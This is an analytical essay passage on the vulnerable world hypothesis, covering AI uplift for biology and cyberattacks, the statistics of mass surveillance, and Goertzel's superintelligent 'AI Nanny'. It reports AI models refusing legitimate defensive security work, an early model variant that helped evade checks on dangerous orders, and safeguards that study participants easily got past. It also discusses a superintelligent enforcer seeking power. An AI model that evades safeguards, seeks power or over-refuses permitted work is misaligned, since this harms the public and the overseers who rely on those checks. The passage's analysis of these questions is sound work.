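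If mass destruction were gradually becoming cheaper, the damage that individuals and small groups can do should already be rising. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post with the same title as Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that it was. Many people in the technology world were warning that guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes were letting fewer people do more and more damage. Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

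Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg looked at the Theoretical Lethality Index, the military historian Trevor Dupuy's measure of how deadly a weapon could be under ideal conditions. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but when it is divided by cost, nuclear weapons score about the same as the AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

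Some of the worst recent cases fit this picture fairly well. An arsonist killed 192 people on the underground in Daegu, South Korea, in 2003, and in 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner, killing the 149 others on board. Nobody could have crashed an airliner 200 years ago, but somebody with a torch could have killed as many people in a crowded theatre. A handful of cases can't replace the missing data series, and they leave out attacks that the police prevented.

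Hanson's point is a good answer to the claim that the danger is visibly growing each year, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, which needs only one sudden jump. In June 1945 the largest bombs in use weighed about ten tonnes. Two months later a single bomb exploded over Hiroshima with the force of some 15,000 tonnes of TNT, an increase that nobody could have predicted from the trend in earlier bombs.

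Sandberg's comparison with the rifle also suggests that price isn't what keeps nuclear weapons out of private hands. Nielsen cites a Brookings Institution estimate of $4.9 million, in 1996 dollars, for an American B83 bomb, including research and testing. That is roughly $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, and many individuals could afford the whole bomb. One of Hanson's readers commented that a thief doesn't even pay what a weapon cost to build. The obstacle is getting the material. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a crude bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. But it still required plutonium, which governments guard closely and nobody knows how to make easily.

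Knowledge is much harder to guard than plutonium, so AI matters to the premise even if it never escapes anyone's control. Nielsen (2025) argued in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on the dangers of superintelligence, that the basic problem is that such a system would confer power and lower the barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not it goes rogue.

Hanson also worried that policy may go badly wrong when people design it around very unlikely, extreme scenarios, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. It is hard to weigh an extreme scenario that calls for more governance against an equally extreme one that calls for less. He suggested studying how poorly policymakers responded to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. His worry applies strongly to a superintelligent enforcer, since its supporters and opponents both rely on such scenarios.

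### What decides whether attack or defence wins?

A cheaper attack doesn't make the world vulnerable if defence gets cheaper at the same rate. One thing to compare is therefore what each side has to spend. An attacker usually needs one weak point, while a defender has to cover them all. Suppose a computer network has 20 hidden flaws, any of which would let an intruder in, and an attacker has an even chance of finding each one. If the defender has already fixed each flaw with a probability of 90 per cent, then the attacker gets in with a probability of

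1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.1)^20 ≈ 64 per cent.

If there is a 99 per cent chance that the defender has fixed each one, the figure falls to about 10 per cent, so a good but incomplete defence achieves surprisingly little.

This calculation assumes that the two sides search for flaws independently, but they may not. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first can remove most of what the attacker would have found. Getting the better tool first can then matter more than having more money.

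Whether defence keeps pace also depends on how long a weakness stays open. A software company can write one fix and copy it to millions of machines almost for free, although many owners are slow to install it. A vaccine takes longer to develop, and every person needs a separate dose.

Finally, much depends on whether a single successful attack spreads. A burglar who picks one lock gets into one house, but an outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks with no further effort from whoever started it. Computer worms also spread, but an engineer can disconnect an infected machine and restore it from a backup, which nobody can do with a person.

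### Biology

Researchers have tested fairly directly whether AI helps beginners do difficult laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They all had safety training and a four-hour course in using AI, but no training in the laboratory work itself. Their tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

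Four people in the AI group finished the core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range still included no effect. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

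Participants may have done poorly because they lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only through hands-on practice, or because the AI gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with choosing the right materials. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) succeeded in the practical part. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right materials and method, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41 per cent.

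That figure could overstate how much the right choice helped, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. But it does mean that wrong advice was part of the barrier, and better models can remove that part. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

On tasks that need only a computer, the effect of AI is much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, which may make the beginners look better than they were. The study was also small, with one group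 of 10 people and another of 47. The AI models often did better alone than with a beginner's help. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

How reassuring the laboratory trial is depends on how much tacit knowledge an attacker would need. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so governments should not rely on inexperience to keep people safe. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that also took part in the last two studies, so these are not three independent opinions. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that AI helps much more with digital analysis than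 with physical work. It also cites an analysis which found that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live human virus. That finding does not show that a beginner would succeed with the guidance, and nobody has published a trial like the 2025 one with the models of late 2026.

Automation could make manual skill less important. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that human experts still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the breakdowns. The demonstrations involved no cells or animals, and they don't show that a beginner could do anything dangerous with such a system.

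AI companies already treat the risk as serious. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with beginners contributed to its decision in 2025 to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, though such trials had typically involved only eight to ten people. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, found that Astra was highly capable but not a distinct step beyond earlier models. The testers also found that an early variant, with its external filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused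 such requests throughout.

The evidence shows that AI can reduce the obstacles to causing a biological catastrophe, but not that a beginner can now cause one. The best trial is also out of date. But a 1.4-fold improvement would matter little by itself, because it would multiply the expected number of attackers by at most about 1.4, while estimates of how many people are willing to attack differ by a factor of a thousand. The danger would come from a much larger change that let anyone with patience do a task that now takes years of training.

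Defence is weaker than attack in biology. The first covid vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, but the virus had already reached nearly every country. A pathogen that spreads well will spread faster than the response unless protection is in place before an attack. Of the technologies now in sight, biotechnology comes closest to a Type-1 vulnerability.

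### Computer security

Cyberattacks have become easier very quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the models try to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy, with help from a security firm and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in.

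AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy test range in every run they completed, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs, at a median cost of $429. Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

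*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. One important security feature was off for technical reasons, the software lacked recent updates, and a setup mistake gave the models better access than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

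Tests on real products gave more moderate results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

AI also helps people find security flaws so they can fix them. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports that AI found flaws in internet-connected devices, including some that critical infrastructure depends on. If the finder reports a flaw and the maker fixes it in time, attackers may never get to use it.

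The number of software flaws that researchers record each year has grown for a long time, but attackers seem to exploit only a small share of them. This growth therefore doesn't show that defence is collapsing, and may only mean that defenders are searching harder. But every new flaw gives attackers an opportunity until the owners of the affected machines patch it, so a lot depends on who finds it first.

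AI companies can give defenders a head start by releasing better tools to them first. In August 2026, days after delaying the release of Astra because of its hacking abilities, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Many defenders had complained that ordinary models refused legitimate work. An organization can also spend $168 to attack its own network before somebody else does. This helps only if it fixes the weaknesses it finds, which may take years for old equipment in a power station or hospital.

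Breaking into a well-protected network has become easy, at least for someone who can use a leading model without its safeguards. But stealing data or halting a company falls far short of devastation in Bostrom's sense. Engineers can restore most computers after an attack, so to cause devastation an attacker would have to do lasting physical damage in many places at once, or use the intrusion to obtain something worse, such as a dangerous AI model or the means to make a weapon. The evidence from computer security shows how suddenly a difficult task can become easy, but it does not establish that a black ball exists.

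### A discovery that its finders are keeping secret

In December 2026 a dilemma rather like Szilard's arose in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding the methods and exact dates of discovery. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

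Unlike Szilard, they have a remedy. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to these standards several years from now, but now plan to do it in the first half of 2027, and they support the government's call for everyone else to hurry. But if the weaknesses allow someone to read encrypted messages, a new standard can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already copied.

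Secrecy can allow some time for this change, but probably not much. Two companies made such discoveries independently within months, and Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Announcing a discovery also helps anyone who is looking, because it tells them there is something to find. Nielsen recounts that the physicist Peter Zimmerman read Ted Taylor's remark about a simple bomb in an interview and then worked out a design for himself.

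Saying too little also does harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled the markets before the companies and the government issued their statements. Outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are without seeing details that could help someone exploit them. Citizens would be in the same position if their government wanted emergency powers against a secret black ball, and they would have less reason to take its word.

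### Technologies nobody has thought of yet

The cryptographic weaknesses had always existed, but nobody knew about them until someone looked with a better tool. The same might be true of a recipe for ruin. Cryptographers encourage each other to look for weaknesses, because a system earns trust by surviving attempts to break it and because early warning gives defenders time to replace it. Nielsen urges scientists not to search for recipes for ruin in the same way. He admits that he is drawn to proving that one exists, but a successful proof could itself be the catastrophe, and there might be no replacement for whatever it showed to be vulnerable.

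The premise has the least evidence where it matters most, on inventions that nobody has imagined. Better trials in biology could show within months whether beginners are getting close to dangerous abilities, and computer security researchers can measure the cost of an attack in dollars. Nobody can run a trial on an unimagined invention. Survival so far is weak evidence, and the trend that Hanson finds missing would be missing even if a sudden jump were coming. A person could reasonably put the chance of a black ball at 5 per cent or at 50, and the existing evidence is not enough to rule out either figure.

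Defence is also hard to judge when the threat is unknown. Some preparations, such as storing food and spare parts for the power grid, would help against many kinds of disaster, but nobody can design a vaccine or a software patch for a threat that hasn't been identified. A government can police work on pathogens by watching laboratories and their suppliers. To police inventions that nobody has imagined, it would have to watch nearly everything, because it wouldn't know which materials, skills or places were relevant.

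## How reliable would preventive policing have to be?

Watching nearly everything is useful only if the police can pick out the few people planning mass destruction and reach them in time. Bostrom says the difficulty depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how much of the preparation an observer could notice, and whether it looks different from lawful behaviour. Enriching uranium takes years and a large plant, whereas in the "easy nukes" scenario a bomb takes a few minutes to build and looks like a school science project. Bostrom thinks it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range, but he does not calculate how reliable its police would have to be.

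### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a system of very intensive surveillance, named after the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. In Bostrom's system, everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted sound and video to the cloud, where AI works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

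If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night. An officer watches and listens, and can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may take the tag off only in spaces covered by other sensors, including most buildings and vehicles. Encryption doesn't hide a plotter's messages, because the cameras film the screen. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. AI and human supervisors watch for abuse by the officers.

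### What would it cost?

Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is a price he hopes technology will make possible, not an estimate of what tags cost now.

The calculation is roughly right. For 8 billion people, the system would cost $1.12 trillion, or about 0.9 per cent of the $126.3 trillion in world output that the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects for 2026. In 2019, when Bostrom's paper came out, the share would have been about 1.2 per cent, since there were 7.7 billion people and output was $88.5 trillion. It was below 1 per cent that year only at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries.

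An average also understates the burden on poorer countries. In a country where output is $1,000 per person, $140 is 14 per cent of it, so richer countries would have to pay for poorer countries' tags.

Wages could easily cost more than the cameras. Suppose the software sends each person's feed to an officer once a week on average, and the officer needs ten minutes to decide that nothing is wrong. At 2,000 working hours a year, that would take about 35 million officers, and paying each one $32,000 would use up the $1.12 trillion. With only one false alarm per person per year, about 670,000 officers would be enough. Whether $140 is realistic therefore depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms.

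Bostrom expects the system to save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so cut spending on police, courts and prisons. But these savings require the authorities to use the system against ordinary crime, which the vulnerable world hypothesis does not justify.

### How many attempts could get through?

Suppose 100 people a year try to release a pathogen, any one success would devastate the world, and the police stop each attempt with probability *s*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a given year is

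1 − *s*^100.

To keep the annual risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent, *s*, the share of attempts the police stop, has to be about 99.99 per cent, so they can miss only one attempt in 10,000. Even then, the risk over a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

| Share of attempts stopped | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
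| 99.99% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 99.9999% | 0.01% | 1% |

The figures depend on the number of attempts, which nobody knows. If only one person a year tried, stopping 99 per cent of attempts would give the same 1 per cent annual risk.

The standard is also much lower for weapons that destroy one city at a time. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, as Bostrom guesses, there would be 8,000 attackers. If each would kill a million people, police who stopped 85 per cent of them would hold the deaths to 1.2 billion, which is his threshold for devastation, but nobody would call that a success. Stopping 99 per cent would still mean losing 80 cities, and stopping 99.99 per cent would reduce the expected loss to less than one city.

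Attacks that take longer to prepare are much easier for the police to catch. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and the system has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it on each day, the plotter's chance of escaping notice is 0.7^30, or about 1 in 44,000. That would meet the 99.99 per cent standard. If the attack takes only one day to prepare, the same system misses 70 per cent of plotters.

The 30-day figure assumes that each day brings an independent chance of catching a plotter, which is optimistic. A disguise that works on Monday will probably work on Tuesday too. Someone might also tamper with a tag so that it sends old footage of its wearer asleep. AI can now break into well-protected networks, so the designers of a worldwide surveillance network could not assume that theirs was secure. If one plotter found such a weakness and published it, others could use it too, and the system's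 past record would no longer be a good guide to its future performance.

### Eight million innocent suspects

A very accurate test can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags if the people it is meant to find are rare enough. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, and the AI flags 99.9 per cent of plotters and clears 99.9 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 7,992 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

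That is the result of screening everyone once. If the system screened everyone afresh every day with the same error rate, it would raise almost 3 billion false alarms a year, or about one per person every 2.7 years.

Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting an attack on that scale, which comes to nearly the same ratio. The test in this example falls well short of even that standard, because a person it flags has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter. Jailing everyone it flagged would mean jailing a thousand innocent people for each guilty one. Bostrom also suggests a milder policy of keeping people under weak suspicion away from the necessary equipment and materials.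 This would be far easier to justify, but it cannot work if the materials are glass and batteries.

The obvious remedy is to have officers review everyone the software flagged. Suppose they judge 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of innocent people correctly, and their errors are independent of the software's. After their review, 80,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion, and about 9 per cent of the suspects would be plotters. Another independent review of the same quality would leave about 800 innocent people and 7,833 plotters, so 91 per cent of the suspects would be guilty.

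But every check also clears some plotters. Together the checks clear 167, or about 2 per cent, which is 200 times the miss rate the pathogen example allows. For three checks together to miss no more than one plotter in 10,000, each could miss only about one in 30,000.

The designers could set the software to flag people on weaker evidence. It would then miss fewer plotters but flag more innocent people, and how many more depends on how much the two groups resemble each other. If the software gives everyone a score, and the scores of plotters and of innocent people follow bell curves of equal width, raising the share of plotters caught from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would raise the number of innocent people flagged from 8 million to about 55 million.

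Bostrom describes a cheap second check. The system could send the flagged video, without identifying details, to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. This could work well even if the citizens were poor judges. Suppose each citizen judges independently, recognizes a real plot only 30 per cent of the time, and wrongly suspects an innocent person 2 per cent of the time. The panel would then miss fewer than one plot in a million and wrongly report about one innocent person in 30,000.

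The panel's members wouldn't be fully independent, though, because they would all be watching the same video. A plotter growing a pathogen in what looks like a home-brewing kit might fool every one of them. Watching the video would also show 100 strangers how somebody was making the weapon.

Checks also take time. At ten minutes each, 8 million reviews would take 100,000 officers more than 13 hours. If inspectors then spent a week on each of the 80,000 people still suspected, 10,000 inspectors would need eight weeks. That might be soon enough to stop someone who needed a year to make a pathogen. It would be too late to stop someone who could build a bomb in an afternoon, unless the police detained everyone first and investigated later. Software could do the later checks faster, which is one reason some authors want to give a machine the final authority.

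### What has mass surveillance caught?

The best-documented test of collecting data on nearly everyone is the American programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' telephone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could start from a number with a suspected link to terrorism and follow its contacts through three steps. If each number had 100 contacts, three steps would reach about a million numbers.

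The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism. The Board, an independent government agency with access to classified material, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records also provided extra leads about people investigators already knew, but these mostly duplicated what the FBI was collecting by other means.

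The N.S.A. programme also helped to show that some foreign plots had no American connection. Elisebeth Collins Cook, a member of the Board, thought her colleagues undervalued this. *Watchdog Report Says N.S.A. Program Is Illegal and Should End* (The New York Times, 2014) reported that she objected to judging the programme only by whether it had stopped an attack, since it also let investigators sort threats by urgency and gave "peace of mind". This is a reasonable defence of one tool among many, but a system that has to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts must be judged mainly by the attacks it stops.

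American surveillance under a different law, Section 702, seems to have done much better. It lets the government collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad, but officials must select each target individually as someone likely to have relevant information. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) calls it one of the country's most valuable foreign intelligence tools. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing included information that the NSA had obtained this way. According to the CIA, the surveillance also helped to stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in Austria in 2024 (Savage and Barnes 2026).

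Both of these endorsements came while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law. The Board's staff wrote the 2026 report when the Board had only one member, too few for a vote. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the resulting doubts about the Board's independence. Inclusion in the President's briefing shows that officials found the information useful, but it does not show that the information prevented an attack.

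Still, the two programmes differ in the way we would expect from the arithmetic of false alarms. Suppose officials draw up a list of 100,000 people that contains 800 of the 8,000 plotters. The same 99.9 per cent test would flag 799 plotters and only about 99 innocent people, so nearly nine flags in ten would be right. But it would miss the 7,200 plotters who aren't on the list. The partial Panopticon that Bostrom mentions, in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags, would have the same weakness. Targeted surveillance can stop many attacks, but it can't come close to stopping all of them unless the authorities already know whom to suspect.

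The 2026 report also gives some idea of how reliably large agencies follow their own procedures. From 2021 to 2024 the NSA complied with the rules for choosing targets at least 99.82 per cent of the time, and the FBI at least 99.96 per cent. These rates are impressive for human organizations, but they still imply more than one error in 10,000, and they measure compliance, which is easier than catching plotters.

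Safeguards can also make detection worse. The FBI's searches for information about Americans in the Section 702 data fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, after Congress tightened the rules. The Board's staff take this mainly as a sign that the reforms are preventing unnecessary searches. But the government also attributed the fall to paperwork, tiredness with audits and fear of punishment for mistakes. The staff warn that agents who avoid necessary searches could miss a threat. The Panopticon's officers would work under similar supervision and might become cautious for the same reasons.

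Neither programme had AI watching everybody and deciding whom to suspect, so they don't show how well the Panopticon would work. Continuous video contains far more information than telephone records, and an AI can watch it without getting bored. But finding out whether such a system was reliable enough would be very hard. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one attempt in 10,000, its operators would have to observe about 30,000 attempts without a miss. At 100 real attempts a year, that would take 300 years. They could stage attempts instead, but these would test the system only against methods the testers had thought of.

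### One country that refuses

All these figures assume that the system covers the whole world. In the extreme case, where one release could kill billions, a single gap in coverage could be enough for the system to fail. Suppose policing is perfect everywhere except in one country of 80 million people, about 1 per cent of humanity. If one person in a million is willing to release the pathogen and 1 per cent are able to, the expected number of people in that country who are both willing and able is 0.8. If its police stop nobody, the chance of a release is 55 per cent. Plotters from elsewhere would also have a strong reason to move there.

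Bostrom compares a country without preventive policing to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if its government is otherwise admirable. The country may not have refused the system on principle. Its government might be too poor to run it, or might lose control of a province in a civil war.

A gap in one country's policing would matter less for city-destroying weapons than for pathogens, because neighbouring countries could search people and goods at the border. A pathogen released inside the country would cross the border in travellers who did not know they were infected.

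Bostrom's answer is global governance strong enough to make every state take part. Without it, the other states would have to persuade, pay or force any state that refused, and force would be extremely dangerous if that state had nuclear weapons. Close surveillance within each state could make the world safer from lone attackers, but Bostrom notes that it might also make wars between states more likely or worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and influencing their citizens.

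### Building it before anyone needs it

Governments that wait until they can see a black ball before building a preventive policing system could have too little warning, because the system would take many years to build. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory published a paper last week, and that a blogger is now posting a way for anybody to use the result for mass destruction.

International agreement could take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could kill much of their population. Scrapping most of their weapons would have reduced the danger and saved trillions of dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A new danger might be harder to agree on, because officials might be unable to explain it without spreading knowledge of how to cause it.

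The timing argument is strong against a plan to build the whole system in an emergency. But having the cameras ready would not be enough. When the blog post appeared, somebody would have to teach the software to recognize an activity that nobody had thought dangerous the day before. The officers would also need to know what to look for, so they would learn something about how to make the weapon. If one in a million officers were willing to use it, a force of 670,000 would have about an even chance of including at least one. Careful screening could reduce that risk. Preparations that began before monitoring was switched on could also escape notice, unless the system had been recording everyone all along.

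Bostrom accepts that even a system kept mostly switched off has some of the drawbacks of full surveillance. He quotes a 2013 warning by Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, that an "architecture of surveillance" would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Taxpayers would have to pay for most of the equipment without getting the savings from lower crime, and people who knew the cameras could be switched on might behave differently even while they were off.

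A possible safeguard is what Bostrom calls structured transparency, in which several independent parties must all give permission before the system can operate, and each official receives only the information the task requires. Requiring more parties would make abuse harder, but it would also make it more likely that one of them delays or blocks the system in an emergency. If five parties each had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing in time, the system would fail to start in 23 per cent of emergencies.

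Bostrom also argues that building the system early might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because a careful project in calm times could prevent a more dangerous one that a frightened government would start in a crisis. This is plausible if such a crisis is likely. If no black ball ever appears, there may be no crisis project to prevent, and people would have accepted the risk of tyranny for nothing.

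## Why would the enforcer have to be a superintelligence?

In the High-tech Panopticon, software watches people, and human officers decide how to respond. Some other authors want a machine far more intelligent than any human to do both jobs worldwide, because they think people cannot police dangerous technology well enough by themselves.

### The AI Nanny

The idea is older than Bostrom's paper. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine that would control the world for a limited time, as a nanny looks after children until they grow up. During that time, people would work out how to reach a good "Singularity", the futurists' name for the moment when machines far more intelligent than humans transform the world.

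Goertzel's argument has five premises: (1) nobody can in practice halt technological progress; (2) as technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources; (3) technological advances also make people less able to monitor what others are developing and to stop disasters in time; (4) an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity; and (5) a permanent or very long halt to new technology would be undesirable. The last premise is a value judgement, and Goertzel regards the others as likely but not certain. He thought recent trends strongly supported the first three, but seven years later Hanson could find no data for the second.

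Goertzel arrived at the Nanny by rejecting the alternatives. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wanted people to give up only selected dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel doubted that slow and unsophisticated regulators could enforce this. Others wanted to give up far more, but Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example. Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped for a "Friendly AI", which would keep its good intentions towards humanity however much it improved itself. Goertzel objected that nobody had any idea how to build one.

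The Nanny's intelligence would be "somewhat above the human level", by which Goertzel means perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, so it would count as a superintelligence. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. Its builders would give it a strong inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

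Besides policing, the Nanny would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would block any technology that threatened its ability to do its work. It would avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals.

Two of these instructions are in tension. The Nanny has to suppress technologies that could challenge it, yet it must let somebody develop the more intelligent AI that will replace it. So it would have to judge which research was leading to a worthy successor and which to a dangerous rival, a question the 200 years were supposed to give humans time to answer.

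In replying to more than a dozen objections, Goertzel concedes that the Nanny would require something like a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He sees no reason for the Nanny to become a dictator, because he takes "power corrupts" to be a claim about human psychology, not about intelligent systems in general. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI with goals would seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this applies mainly to AIs that compete with others of similar strength. That reply is weak, since extra resources help with almost any goal, even without rivals.

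He admits that specifying the goals precisely is a tough problem with no perfect solution. He considers what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, and answers only "Oops." He finds the idea odious, but says the same of government, and asks his critics for a realistic alternative that is less odious.

The time limit makes the proposal easier to accept. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary. But governments can end an expiring treaty by declining to renew it, whereas the Nanny's rule ends on schedule only if the machine still follows an instruction that people gave it 200 years earlier. The journal version of the proposal, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), also allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever,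 which is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's fifth premise.

### Is a nanny any easier to build?

The best-known technical objection is to the fourth premise. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a Friendly AI, according to *Nanny AI*, a LessWrong encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg.

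The enforcer would need superintelligence to meet its own design requirements. To avoid doing what a strong majority would oppose, it must predict what billions of people would think of plans they have never heard of. To take criticism seriously, it must go on accepting correction even when it is much more intelligent than its critics. Goertzel replies that a Friendly AI would also have to keep its goals intact while repeatedly rewriting itself, and that this is the really hard part. The Nanny may avoid that problem and still face all the others. Its main attraction was that people could have it sooner, so if it takes almost as long to build as a Friendly AI, it cannot serve as a stopgap.

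### Supersingleton, guardian and AI police

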